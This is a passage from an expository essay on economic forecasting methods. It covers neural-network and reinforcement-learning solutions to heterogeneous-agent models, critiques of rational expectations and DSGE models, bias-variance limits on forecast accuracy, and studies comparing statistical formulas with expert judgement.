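### Neural networks

Kase, Melosi and Rottner (2025), in *Estimating nonlinear heterogeneous agent models with neural networks*, also keep the nonlinear relationships among economy-wide totals. They use a neural network, a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, to calculate people's decisions from the state of the economy. There is no list of correct decisions to train it on, so the computer puts the network's decisions into the model's equations, measures how far each equation is from holding, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gaps.

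This eases the curse of dimensionality because the computer draws its training points from simulations of the model instead of using every point on a grid. The computation therefore focuses on conditions that the economy is likely to reach.

Kase and colleagues also replaced the infinitely many households of the usual theory with a finite number and tracked each one. They gave the network the model's parameters, such as how much households dislike risk, as extra inputs, so that it learns the solution for a whole range of parameter values at once. Estimation would normally require a new solution at each of hundreds of thousands of values.

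Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. In slides for a Bank of Spain conference in November 2025, Kase and colleagues used 500,000 training steps for a three-equation model simple enough to solve by hand. After training, the network gives the solution for any parameter values within the chosen range in a fraction of a second. A second network learns how well each set of values fits the data.

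The method reproduced the exact solution of that small model. It also recovered the correct parameters from data that Kase and colleagues simulated with a HANK model in which interest rates cannot fall below zero. They then fitted such a model to US data and found an effect that a linear model would miss. When households face more risk to their own incomes, they save more, which pushes interest rates down. Rates then hit zero more often, and the central bank loses its ability to steady the economy, so output and inflation swing more widely. In the fitted model, personal income risk accounted for a large share of the fluctuations in the national figures, mainly because rates could not fall below zero.

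The method makes the master equation manageable but no more realistic, because the people in the model still have rational expectations. In principle, each household bases its decisions on the condition of every other household that the computer tracks.

### Learning from simulated prices

Yang, Moll and colleagues remove the distribution from the household's decision. Their households consider only their own wealth and income, current productivity and current prices. The method draws on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying them out and observing the rewards.

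The computer starts with a guessed rule for how much a household should consume in each situation. It simulates several hundred possible histories of the economy in which everyone follows that rule, and averages households' lifetime satisfaction. It then changes the rule slightly in the direction that would raise this average and simulates again. It holds prices fixed while calculating the change, since no single household is large enough to affect them. The rule converged after roughly 440 to 500 rounds.

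Yang and colleagues call the method structural because households already know their own budgets and how their incomes tend to change. The computer can calculate exactly how an extra pound of saving changes next year's wealth, and needs the simulations only for prices and productivity. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Krusell and Smith had to keep re-estimating a forecasting rule for the economy until it was consistent with itself, while Yang and colleagues search directly for the decision rule.

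The method also avoids the problem that the teams working on Huggett's model could not solve. The decision rule already gives each household's saving at every possible interest rate, so the computer can add up these amounts and pick the rate at which total net saving is zero.

The table compares solution times in seconds. The time for Auclert and colleagues is the total for the steady state, the household tables and the responses to all shocks.

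| Model | Auclert and colleagues (laptop) | Yang and colleagues (one Nvidia A100 graphics processor) |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell–Smith | 0.5 | 57 |
| Huggett with economy-wide shocks | – | 75 |
| HANK, one kind of savings | 2.3 | 200 |
| HANK, two kinds of savings | 20 | – |

The two one-asset HANK models differ in detail and were run on different machines. Even so, keeping the curves clearly takes a lot of computing time, though three minutes is no longer much of an obstacle.

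Yang and colleagues checked the accuracy of their method by comparing it with a neural-network solution of the Krusell–Smith economy under rational expectations. With the same starting distribution and the same shocks, the two methods produced almost identical paths of consumption and capital. In the Huggett model, letting households look at last year's interest rate as well as this year's hardly changed their decisions. The evidence is weaker for the HANK model, for which they have no rational-expectations benchmark. They report that its decision rules were stable and that demand for bonds differed from supply by 0.22 percent on average.

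The decision rules are least certain in situations that the simulations rarely reach. In these tests, that means households with great wealth, and the uncertainty does little harm because hardly anyone is that rich. It could matter more for financial crises, which Yang and colleagues name as a promising use of the method. Crises are also rare, so a computer might need many more simulated histories to work out how people should behave in one.

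### Moll's objection to rational expectations

Moll thinks economists have put too much effort into a problem that no real household solves. He imagines living in one of these models and trying to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage. To do this rationally, he would have to forecast who will own which assets across the whole economy. If specialists with the best computers struggle to do that, it makes little sense to assume that ordinary households can.

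Oskar Morgenstern made this complaint in 1935, before the theory of rational expectations existed. He objected to the assumption of perfect foresight because it required each person to know how everyone else's actions would affect prices. Moll accepts that a similar objection applies to one-household models, but considers it much stronger when there are many households. He adds that rational expectations became popular because they made models easier to compute, but that they make models with many households harder to compute.

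He proposes that people in the model forecast prices directly, as they presumably do in real life. This leaves open how they make those forecasts, and he sets three criteria for any answer.

- It should make the model easier to solve. This rules out the standard versions of several popular theories, such as "diagnostic expectations", in which people exaggerate the importance of recent news. These theories start with the rational forecast and then distort it, so an economist has to solve the master equation before adding the mistakes.
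- It should agree with evidence on what people actually expect. In surveys people disagree widely, while under rational expectations everyone shares the same view. People also let one experience colour unrelated forecasts. For example, those who have been refused credit become gloomier about inflation, unemployment and share prices.
- Beliefs should respond to reality. In familiar conditions, people's price forecasts should be roughly right. When policy changes, their forecasts should change too, or the model will be open to the Lucas critique.

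Putting survey answers straight into a model satisfies the second criterion but not the third, because answers given under one policy don't show what people would expect under another. Researchers can describe a hypothetical policy and ask people what they think would happen, but each policy then needs its own survey question.

Learning from experience does better on the third criterion. Suppose producers in Muth's market, again with β and γ equal to 1 and a shock of 2 every year, expect the average of all past prices. They start by expecting 0, and the price is −2. They then expect −2, and the price is 0. The average is now −1, so they expect −1, and the price is −1 from then on. They have reached the rational forecast without knowing any of the model's equations. Theorems show that this can happen in more complicated models too, but the conditions are strong and the process can be slow.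 If the economy keeps changing, people may never reach the rational forecast.

Yang and colleagues say that their method meets the first and third criteria but not the second. They present it as a way to compute an equilibrium, not as a realistic account of how people learn.

Someone who shares Friedman's view of assumptions could answer Moll that households need not solve the master equation as long as they behave roughly as if they had. The comparison in the Krusell–Smith economy supports this answer, because simulated households that looked only at prices produced nearly the same totals as those that tracked the whole distribution. But it supports Moll's practical advice equally well, because economists could have skipped the hard problem and got nearly the same totals. The comparison doesn't show how real people form expectations, because both groups lived in an economy whose rules never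 changed, and the computer worked out the best decisions for each group given the information that group had.

Krusell and Smith's own answer was that households that track only average capital are already less than fully rational. Moll doubts that anyone forecasts the average wealth of Americans to predict interest rates. He prefers a version of their method that several economists have used, in which households track prices directly.

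A harder objection to answer is that, as the economist Thomas Sargent put it, there is only one way to be right and an infinite number of ways to be wrong. If economists can choose any beliefs for the people in their models, they can explain almost any episode after the fact. Moll's criteria narrow the choice of theories but do not single one out, and he says he knows the problem but not the solution.

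The survey evidence is also less reliable than Moll's second criterion might suggest. People who are unsure of an answer tend to give a probability close to 50 percent. They therefore look pessimistic when asked for the chance that inflation will exceed 10 percent, and optimistic when asked for the chance that it will exceed zero. Some of the disagreement in surveys may therefore come from confusion about the question. Moll acknowledges this and wants economists to use survey data with care.

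I find the practical side of Moll's case stronger than the philosophical side.

### Whether the new methods improve forecasts

Auclert, Kase, Yang and their colleagues judged their methods by speed and by agreement with other solutions. Kase and colleagues also checked how well a fitted model matched past US data. None of these is an out-of-sample test, so they don't show whether the models predict next year's growth or inflation better than an autoregression does.

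*Estimating HANK for Central Banks* (Acharya, Chen, Del Negro and colleagues, 2023) compared the out-of-sample forecasts of a prominent HANK model with those of a standard one-household DSGE model. The HANK model was notably less accurate for output and other measures of real activity. Its consumption forecasts were also disappointing, even though the models differ most in how they treat household spending.

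The Krusell–Smith result suggests one reason more realistic households may improve forecasts little. If average capital alone predicts next quarter's capital almost perfectly, a forecaster who wants only the totals gains almost nothing from knowing how capital is distributed across households. HANK models differ more from the one-household case, but they also have more parts that can be wrong.

Central banks mostly use these models for purposes other than forecasting. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), in *Still fit for purpose*, credit the sequence-space Jacobian and neural networks with making full HANK models practical for policy work. ECB economists use the models to study how interest rate changes affect rich and poor households differently, and how monetary and fiscal policy could work together when energy prices rise. To make its main forecasting models more accurate, the ECB has re-estimated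 their equations on data covering a longer period and changed how the models pass energy prices through to other prices.

Faster methods make it easier to find out whether detailed models can forecast. A fair test requires refitting the model at each past date. At the speeds Auclert and colleagues report for their largest model, a laptop would take about nine hours in total to find the best-fitting parameters for each of 60 quarters, and about a month to map out the full uncertainty for all of them. Kase and colleagues propose to shorten this further by training their second network on possible future data, so that it can assess new figures as soon as they come out.

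## Statistical theory and why small models often forecast better

A realistic model can forecast worse than a crude one because economists have to estimate its parameters from a short run of data. Every estimate depends partly on which shocks happened to hit during the sample years, and the resulting errors carry over into the forecasts. A model with more parameters to estimate has more of these errors. This may partly explain why the HANK model that Acharya, Chen, Del Negro and colleagues tested forecast output less accurately than a model with one household.

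### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine that history could run many times, with the same economy but different shocks. In each run an economist fits the same model to the data and forecasts the same quarter. The expected squared error of the forecast then has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is the variance of the shocks that arrive after the forecast, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the average of the economist's forecasts across possible histories and the best possible forecast. Variance is the spread of those forecasts around their average. The three parts add up because later shocks are unrelated to earlier estimation errors.

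A model that leaves out something important usually has more bias, and a model with many numbers to estimate has more variance.

| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.64 |
| Detailed | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.73 |

The detailed model describes the economy better, yet its typical forecast error is about 5 percent larger. With enough additional data it would forecast better than the small model, because variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations. With twice as much data, the totals would be 2.60 for the small model and 2.55 for the detailed one. The two would be equal with 1.75 times the original data. An economist who started with 160 quarters would have to wait another 30 years for that much data, and the economy would have to stay the same throughout.

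### Counting coefficients

A vector autoregression that forecasts 7 variables from their values in the previous 4 quarters has 7 × 4 + 1 = 29 coefficients per equation, counting the constant, and 203 in all. With 20 variables, it has 81 per equation and 1,620 in all, which an economist might have to estimate from 160 quarters of data.

A rule of thumb from regression theory is that fitting *k* coefficients to *T* observations adds about *k*/*T* times the noise to the expected squared error. With noise of 2.0 and 160 quarters, an autoregression with one lag and a constant adds 0.025, the seven-variable VAR adds 0.36 and the 20-variable VAR adds about 1.0. The rule is accurate only when *k* is small compared with *T*, so it understates the added error for the largest model. Extra variables improve the forecast only if they reduce bias² by more than the error they add through estimation.

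Economists who want to use many series compress them first. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, had 229 quarterly series for Canada but only 141 quarters. If an equation had a coefficient for each series, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the past perfectly. They instead used a factor model, which replaces the series with a few weighted averages, in their case at most four, that capture most of the series' common movement. They also averaged the forecasts of different models with equal weights, which adds nothing to estimate and often works very well. Even so, they say a plain autoregression is often competitive with much more elaborate models.

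### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls estimates towards a value chosen in advance, often zero, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Suppose the true coefficient on a variable is 0.3 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.4, so its expected squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Dropping the variable sets the coefficient to zero, which gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Halving the estimate instead gives a squared bias of 0.15² = 0.0225 and a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, a total of about 0.06, which is lower than either alternative. But if the true coefficient were 1, halving would give an expected squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.16 for the plain estimate, so shrinkage does harm when the chosen value is far from the truth.

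Bayesian statistics systematically combines the data with a prior, which is a starting belief about each coefficient and how firmly to hold it. The more informative the data are, the less the prior influences the estimate. The "Minnesota prior", a common choice for VARs, pulls each equation towards the rule that a variable's next value will equal its latest one. This makes a 20-variable VAR usable, because most of its coefficients stay near zero unless the data strongly favour another value.

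Economic theory can also supply the values to shrink towards. In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed pulling a VAR towards a DSGE model, in effect by adding artificial data from the DSGE model to the real data. A DSGE model is itself a severe restriction. The best-known one, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, covers seven variables. The version used in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib, Tan and Zhang, 2026) has 29 structural parameters and another 21 for the changing size of shocks, while a VAR with four lags in the same variables has 203 coefficients. Economists usually need priors even for the DSGE model's parameters, and Guerron-Quintana and Nason (2025) list choosing these priors as a standard step in estimating such a model.

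Pagan and Wickens (2019) call theory used in this way a straitjacket. They found that two published DSGE models failed to match the data by a large margin. They still saw a strong argument for the straitjacket, because it enforces some desirable behaviour and makes researchers explain any lasting drift in the data. A wrong theory can still improve a forecast if it removes more variance than it adds bias.

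### Why older data lose value

A longer sample reduces the variance of an estimate, but it can add bias if it includes data from before a structural break. Suppose an economist wants to estimate current average growth, which fell to 2 percent after decades at 3 percent. Quarterly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each quarter is independent of the last.

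| Situation | Squared error using only data since the break | Squared error using all 160 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 1 point, 10 years ago | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Fall of 1 point, 2 years ago | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Fall of half a point, 2 years ago | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When a structural break is small and recent, data from before it are still worth using, even though they describe an economy that has since changed. In practice, the economist doesn't know how large the break was, and after two years may not even know that there was one.

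The statisticians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon argued that DSGE models break down in crises because their parameters and the variance of their shocks stay fixed while the economy changes. *Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a post on the blog longandvariable, objected that economists also have DSGE models in which these vary over time. Such models address the criticism, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same data, so higher variance offsets part of the reduction in bias.

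### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Better estimation cannot remove noise, and noise makes up more of the error as forecasts reach further ahead. In a first-order autoregression, a share ρ of this quarter's deviation from the average carries over to the next quarter. The best forecast *h* quarters ahead is therefore the average plus ρʰ times today's deviation. The variance of that forecast is ρ²ʰ times the variance of the series, so past values can predict at most a share ρ²ʰ of the variation.

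| Quarters ahead | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 53% |
| 4 | less than 0.1% | 0.4% | 43% |

The gain in accuracy is even smaller than these figures suggest. Predicting 25 percent of the variance lowers the RMSE by only 13 percent compared with always forecasting the average, because √0.75 is about 0.87. The economist also has to estimate ρ, and *Content Horizons For Forecasts Of Economic Time Series* (Galbraith, 1999) shows how uncertainty in that estimate reduces the gain. With ρ = 0.5 and 100 quarters of data, this uncertainty cancels about half of the already tiny gain from forecasting four quarters ahead.

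The ceiling applies to forecasters who use only the variable's own past. Someone who knows of a tax rise due next spring may do better, so the actual limit has to be estimated from data. Galbraith and Tkacz define a forecast's content as the percentage by which its mean squared error is lower than that of forecasting the average. The content horizon is the point beyond which the forecast is no more accurate than the average, and it ranges from one or two months or quarters to several years, depending on the series. Weather forecasters broadly keep within their horizon and seldom publish daily temperatures more than seven days ahead. Economists often forecast beyond theirs, and Galbraith and Tkacz found many published studies with forecasts well past their estimates of the horizon. They also cite earlier work in which factor models reduced errors within the horizon but barely extended it.

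Forecasts of growth and inflation are informative only a few quarters ahead. *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) tested the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries from 1996 to 2016, and for the euro area from 2004. One test checks whether the mean squared error is clearly below the variance of the outcomes, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. For quarterly GDP growth, the median country's forecasts were informative up to 1.5 quarters ahead by the error test and 2 quarters by the correlation test. For consumer price inflation, both tests gave 3 quarters. The results for single countries are less certain. For Italian growth, for example, the two tests gave one quarter and five quarters.

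Inflation looks easier to predict only because the inflation forecasts were for the change over a year, which is roughly the sum of four quarterly changes. Suppose quarterly changes are unpredictable, independent and equally variable. In the year ending with the current quarter, three of the four quarters are already over and their changes known, so 75 percent of the variance of the yearly change is predictable. The share falls to 50 percent for the year ending next quarter and 25 percent for the year ending the quarter after that. An economist with no skill would therefore produce informative forecasts of yearly inflation two quarters ahead. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that professional forecasts of inflation in a single quarter are probably useful only for the current quarter.

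The same effect explains much of the disagreement in earlier research. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) reports that Galbraith and Tkacz found forecasts of growth over a quarter barely informative beyond one quarter, but forecasts of growth over a year informative for about four. For growth between calendar years, Gultekin Isiklar and Kajal Lahiri put the limit at six quarters. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) finds a similar pattern for Germany. In a model set to match the errors of German GDP forecasts, the typical error grows steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks ahead and hardly grows beyond 80 weeks, when the forecasts have almost no information left to lose.

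US survey forecasts also stay close to the average. According to *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), the mean SPF forecast of growth three quarters ahead accounted for only 4 to 5 percent of the variance of actual growth. It never predicted a fall in output between 1970 and 2016. A good forecaster with so little information would do the same. If growth averages 3 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 5 percent of its variance is predictable, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A forecast below zero would then be more than four standard deviations from the average.

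Breitung and Knüppel give reasons not to treat their limits as final. Twenty years of data may not be enough to detect slight information in long-horizon forecasts, and the tests assume that the average of each variable never changes. A forecaster who noticed a lasting fall in average growth could make useful forecasts years ahead. In the updated analysis (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021), forecasts were still barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

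### Fitting a DSGE model to the wrong data

Theory can make up for scarce data only if it restricts a model in the right way. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022) tests this by swapping the data series in the Smets–Wouters model, so that it receives, for example, wages labelled as output or hours worked labelled as inflation. Swapping the series would not affect a VAR's forecasts, because a VAR treats all variables alike. But a DSGE model gives each variable its own role, so wrong labels should make its forecasts much worse.

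Seven series have 5,040 possible orders, and only one is correct. McDonald and Shalizi fitted the model to each order using 200 quarters of US data, then tested its forecasts on the next 51.

| Measure | Wrong orders that beat the correct one |
|---|---|
| Squared forecast errors relative to those of the correct order | 38% |
| Squared forecast errors relative to each series' variance | 51% |
| Probability that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes | 8% |
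| Fit to the first 200 quarters, including the priors | 0% |

The order of the variables that scored best on the probability measure had output labelled as inflation, wages as output, inflation as consumption and consumption as wages. McDonald and Shalizi concluded that the model probably captures nothing essential about the structure of the economy.

The table also supports a milder reading. On the measures that judge a whole set of probabilities, the correct order did much better than most wrong ones, though the 0 percent is less impressive than it looks because Smets and Wouters chose their priors with the correct labels in mind. The correct order's squared errors were easy to beat. They averaged 1.39 relative to the variance, and a value above 1 means roughly that always forecasting the average would have been more accurate. After the 2009 recession, the model kept predicting a strong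 recovery that did not happen.

McDonald and Shalizi also asked whether economists could estimate the model if it were true. They simulated up to about 275 years of data from the model and refitted it to that data, starting the search at the true parameter values to give it the best chance. Forecasts improved until the sample reached about 100 years, then levelled off slightly short of the accuracy the true parameters would achieve. Some parameter estimates settled at wrong values, including the response of work to wages, which came out about 93 percent too low.

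DSGE modellers soon found mistakes in the code. The economist Josh Brault, whose thread himaginary (2022) reproduces, showed that the simulation multiplied each shock by its standard deviation twice. A shock that should have had a standard deviation of 0.5 had one of 0.25, so the simulated economy fluctuated far too little. A typing error had also given two unrelated parameters the same value. The scaling mistake mainly affected the simulated data, but the typing error was in the code that solves the model, which both experiments used. In a December 2022 update to *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* (2022), Shalizi accepted that the bugs affected all the numerical results and promised to rerun everything. He still trusted the general shape of the results because an older, simpler model had behaved the same way with standard software, but he added that readers could reasonably be less confident than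 he was.

Others disputed the recovery test itself. Users on the forum for Dynare, the usual software for DSGE models, pointed out that similar exercises had worked well, including one by Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe in 2012. One user noted that economists already fix some parameters in advance because the data contain little information about them. McDonald and Shalizi were also wrong to think that nobody had run simulation tests on this model, as Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) acknowledged in a correction. *Testing DSGE models by indirect inference and other methods*, by Le, Meenagh and colleagues, had used simulations to compare ways of testing versions of the model.

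These replies weaken the recovery test more than the swap test, which used real data. The swap test matters most for a defence of DSGE models that does not depend on forecasting. In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2017) argue that these models are the only place where economists can run experiments. Such an experiment is informative only if the model's parameters describe what their names suggest. If corrected code confirmed that many parameters barely change when wage data replace output data, economists would have good reason to doubt that the parameters meet this condition.

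### Training a transformer on simulated economies

Chib and colleagues used the same Smets–Wouters model to generate training data for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Transformers normally need millions of examples, far more than the quarterly record contains.

The researchers first estimated the DSGE model on the 50 quarters from 1947 to 1959, adding shocks that are occasionally extreme and whose typical size changes over time. This gave a range of plausible parameter values, from which they drew 10,000 sets. They simulated 1,000 quarters with each set, producing 10 million artificial quarters in total. They then sorted each variable's values into ten bins, from very low to very high, so that forecasting the next quarter became like predicting the next word in a text. Seven small transformers, one for each variable, received the last four quarters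 of all seven variables and gave a probability for each bin. Each transformer had about 52,500 adjustable numbers.

The real training data covered 231 quarters from 1960 to 2017. Language models are usually trained on the large data set first and adjusted on the small one afterwards, but Chib and colleagues expected that so few real quarters would then have almost no effect on the model. They instead mixed the two from the start, making every batch 10 percent real data and 90 percent simulated data. The mixture works like a prior, and the simulated share determines how strongly the theory constrains the transformer.

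They tested one-quarter-ahead forecasts against a VAR with four lags over the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, which include the pandemic. The table converts the scores into the number of correct bins and the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the bin that occurred. Random guessing would give about 3 correct bins and a probability of 10 percent.

| Variable | Correct bins, VAR | Correct bins, transformer | Probability, VAR | Probability, transformer |
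|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 | 4 | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| Consumption growth | 5 | 6 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Investment growth | 5 | 5 | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| Wage growth | 4 | 4 | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Hours worked | 25 | 25 | 63% | 50% |
| Inflation | 6 | 6 | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Interest rate | 15 | 22 | 20% | 42% |

The transformer was clearly better than the VAR for interest rates. It also beat the VAR for output growth, but it did only about as well as random guessing, while the VAR did much worse. The VAR's forecasts were overconfident and gave very low probabilities to outcomes that then happened. Two extra correct bins out of 31 could easily be luck.

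Chib and colleagues then reversed the mixture, to 90 percent real data and 10 percent simulated. The number of interest-rate forecasts in the correct bin fell from 22 to 18, and the probability given to the actual outcome fell for every variable except hours worked. They blame overfitting, which the decomposition predicts for a model with 52,500 adjustable numbers and only 231 quarters of real data. They suggest that the forecasts of hours worked improved because the DSGE model describes that variable badly, so relying less on the model reduced the bias.

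This is evidence that theory can guide a flexible model when data are scarce, even a theory fitted only to the years before 1960. It is weaker evidence that the transformer forecasts well. Chib and colleagues compared it with a plain seven-variable VAR, the kind of model that loses the most accuracy when the record is short. They did not compare it with a simple autoregression, a VAR with shrinkage or the DSGE model's own forecasts.

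The experiment also does not show whether the economic theory in the simulations was responsible for the result. The artificial histories also contain ordinary patterns, such as interest rates that move slowly and growth that returns to its average, which a VAR with shrinkage could have simulated too. Training one transformer on VAR-simulated histories and another on DSGE histories with the labels swapped would show how much the theory contributes.

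## Comparisons of formulas with expert judgement outside economics

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, mostly on questions about individuals, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these comparisons. Once a statistical error in one study was corrected, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in all of them.

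### How the comparisons work

In these studies, an expert and a formula predict the same outcomes for the same people. Researchers then count how often each was right, or measure how closely the predictions match the results. The formula can be any fixed procedure that a clerk could carry out, from a tally to a regression equation. The expert thinks about the facts, and sometimes discusses them with others, before making a prediction.

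The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison of a formula with expert judgement in 1928, using parole records from Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable for each man. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole about as well as the tally did. When they predicted failure, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent, and the tally matched the better one. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every man.

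Experts often had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test scores, school records, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only an aptitude score and high-school grades, yet it did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises a much larger set of studies and reports none in which the formula had more information than the expert. In most of them the expert had more, so better information cannot explain the formulas' success.

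### What 136 studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analyses that larger set in full, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than expert judgement on average.

Grove and Meehl found that the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. They called a difference clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent of predictions correct, and admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary. More studies would count as about equal under a stricter threshold, and fewer under a looser one.

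Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found formulas substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. The counts above, which correspond to 47 and 6 percent, use the median of each study's comparisons, of which there were 617 in all. The 16 percent may come from a different way of getting a single result from a study that made several comparisons. A looser threshold cannot explain it, because that would also have raised the formulas' share above 47 percent. A later analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in 2006, had similar results. Recht reports that 52 percent of its 48 results favoured formulas and 10 percent favoured experts.

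Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when their information included a clinical interview, which many professionals value highly.

Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts did better than formulas and found none. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and the experts' extra information. Meehl had defended formulas for four decades by then, and the article is openly combative. But many of the researchers who ran the studies had hoped that the experts would do better, and Meehl himself had once tried to produce such a result.

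### Why simple formulas beat experts

Experts apply their own standards inconsistently. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes two applicants to graduate school. Applicant A has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Because test scores and grades are on different scales, an admissions officer must convert each to standard deviations from the applicants' average before adding them.

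Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A is then 1.33 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades. B is 0.4 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades. The officer gives the test twice the weight of grades on Monday and equal weight on Tuesday.

| Weight on the test (grades = 1) | A's total | B's total | Choice |
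|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 2 | 1.87 | 1.60 | A |
| Tuesday: 1 | 0.53 | 1.20 | B |
| Formula fitted to the officer: 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | B |

The officer chooses a different applicant each day, although the facts are the same. A statistician who fitted a formula to many of this officer's decisions would find an average weight of about 1.5, and the formula would choose B every time. This would remove the day-to-day variation, though the weights may not be the best ones.

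A formula fitted to an expert's judgements is often more accurate than the expert. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. Other researchers found the same effect in 15 studies, though the gain was usually small.

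Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column is for a regression tested out of sample.

| Prediction | Experts | Formulas fitted to experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
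| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Formulas with random weights did about as well as the formulas fitted to experts' judgements, or better. The success of bootstrapping therefore doesn't show that experts weight the facts well. To do as well as the fitted formulas, a formula only had to be consistent and count each fact in the right direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

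The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to agree. If two facts are unrelated and equally variable, a sum that gives the first twice the weight of the second has a correlation of 0.8 with a sum that does the reverse. Equal weights also have no estimation error, the same advantage that small forecasting models have. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a regression needs 15 to 20 observations per fact to predict new cases better than equal weights do. Regression was clearly better only for neurosis and psychosis, where there were 861 patients and 11 test scores, compared with 90 students and 10 facts for grades.

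Simple sums did worse than weighted formulas in Grove and Meehl's larger collection. This seems to contradict Dawes's result, but Grove and Meehl were describing sums of raw scores. If a test score of 750 is added to a grade of 3.3, the total depends almost entirely on the test, so Dawes put all the facts on the same scale first.

One of Dawes's examples is closer to economics. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. Using five financial ratios, they classified an average of 44.4 firms correctly. A rule that used only the ratio of assets to liabilities got 48 right, and nine officers did better. Bootstrapping appeared to fail here, because formulas fitted to the officers' judgements averaged 43.3. But some of the ratios had extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled them, 72 percent of the formulas beat the officers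 they copied.

A formula can predict better than experts and still be inaccurate. The equal-weights formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings, so they accounted for 23 percent of the variation in those ratings, while the admissions committee's judgements accounted for about 4 percent. A university dean told Dawes that doubling a tiny correlation still gave almost nothing. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the remaining variation could be predicted.

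### When an expert knows a decisive fact

Meehl himself raised the main objection to formulas. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and someone then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to trust the equation. Such facts can together affect many cases, even if each one is too rare to include in a formula.

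Grove and Meehl argue that experts are not usually right when they disagree with a formula. When the two agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. Experts remember the occasions when overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake, and overlook those when it would have caused one.

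Some overrides can still improve on the formula. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases. In 4 of them, the expert knows a decisive fact and is right. In the other 16, the expert has only the usual facts, weighs them inconsistently, and is right in 4. Overall, the expert is right in 8 cases and the formula in 12. An expert who overrode the formula only in the first 4 cases would be right in 16.

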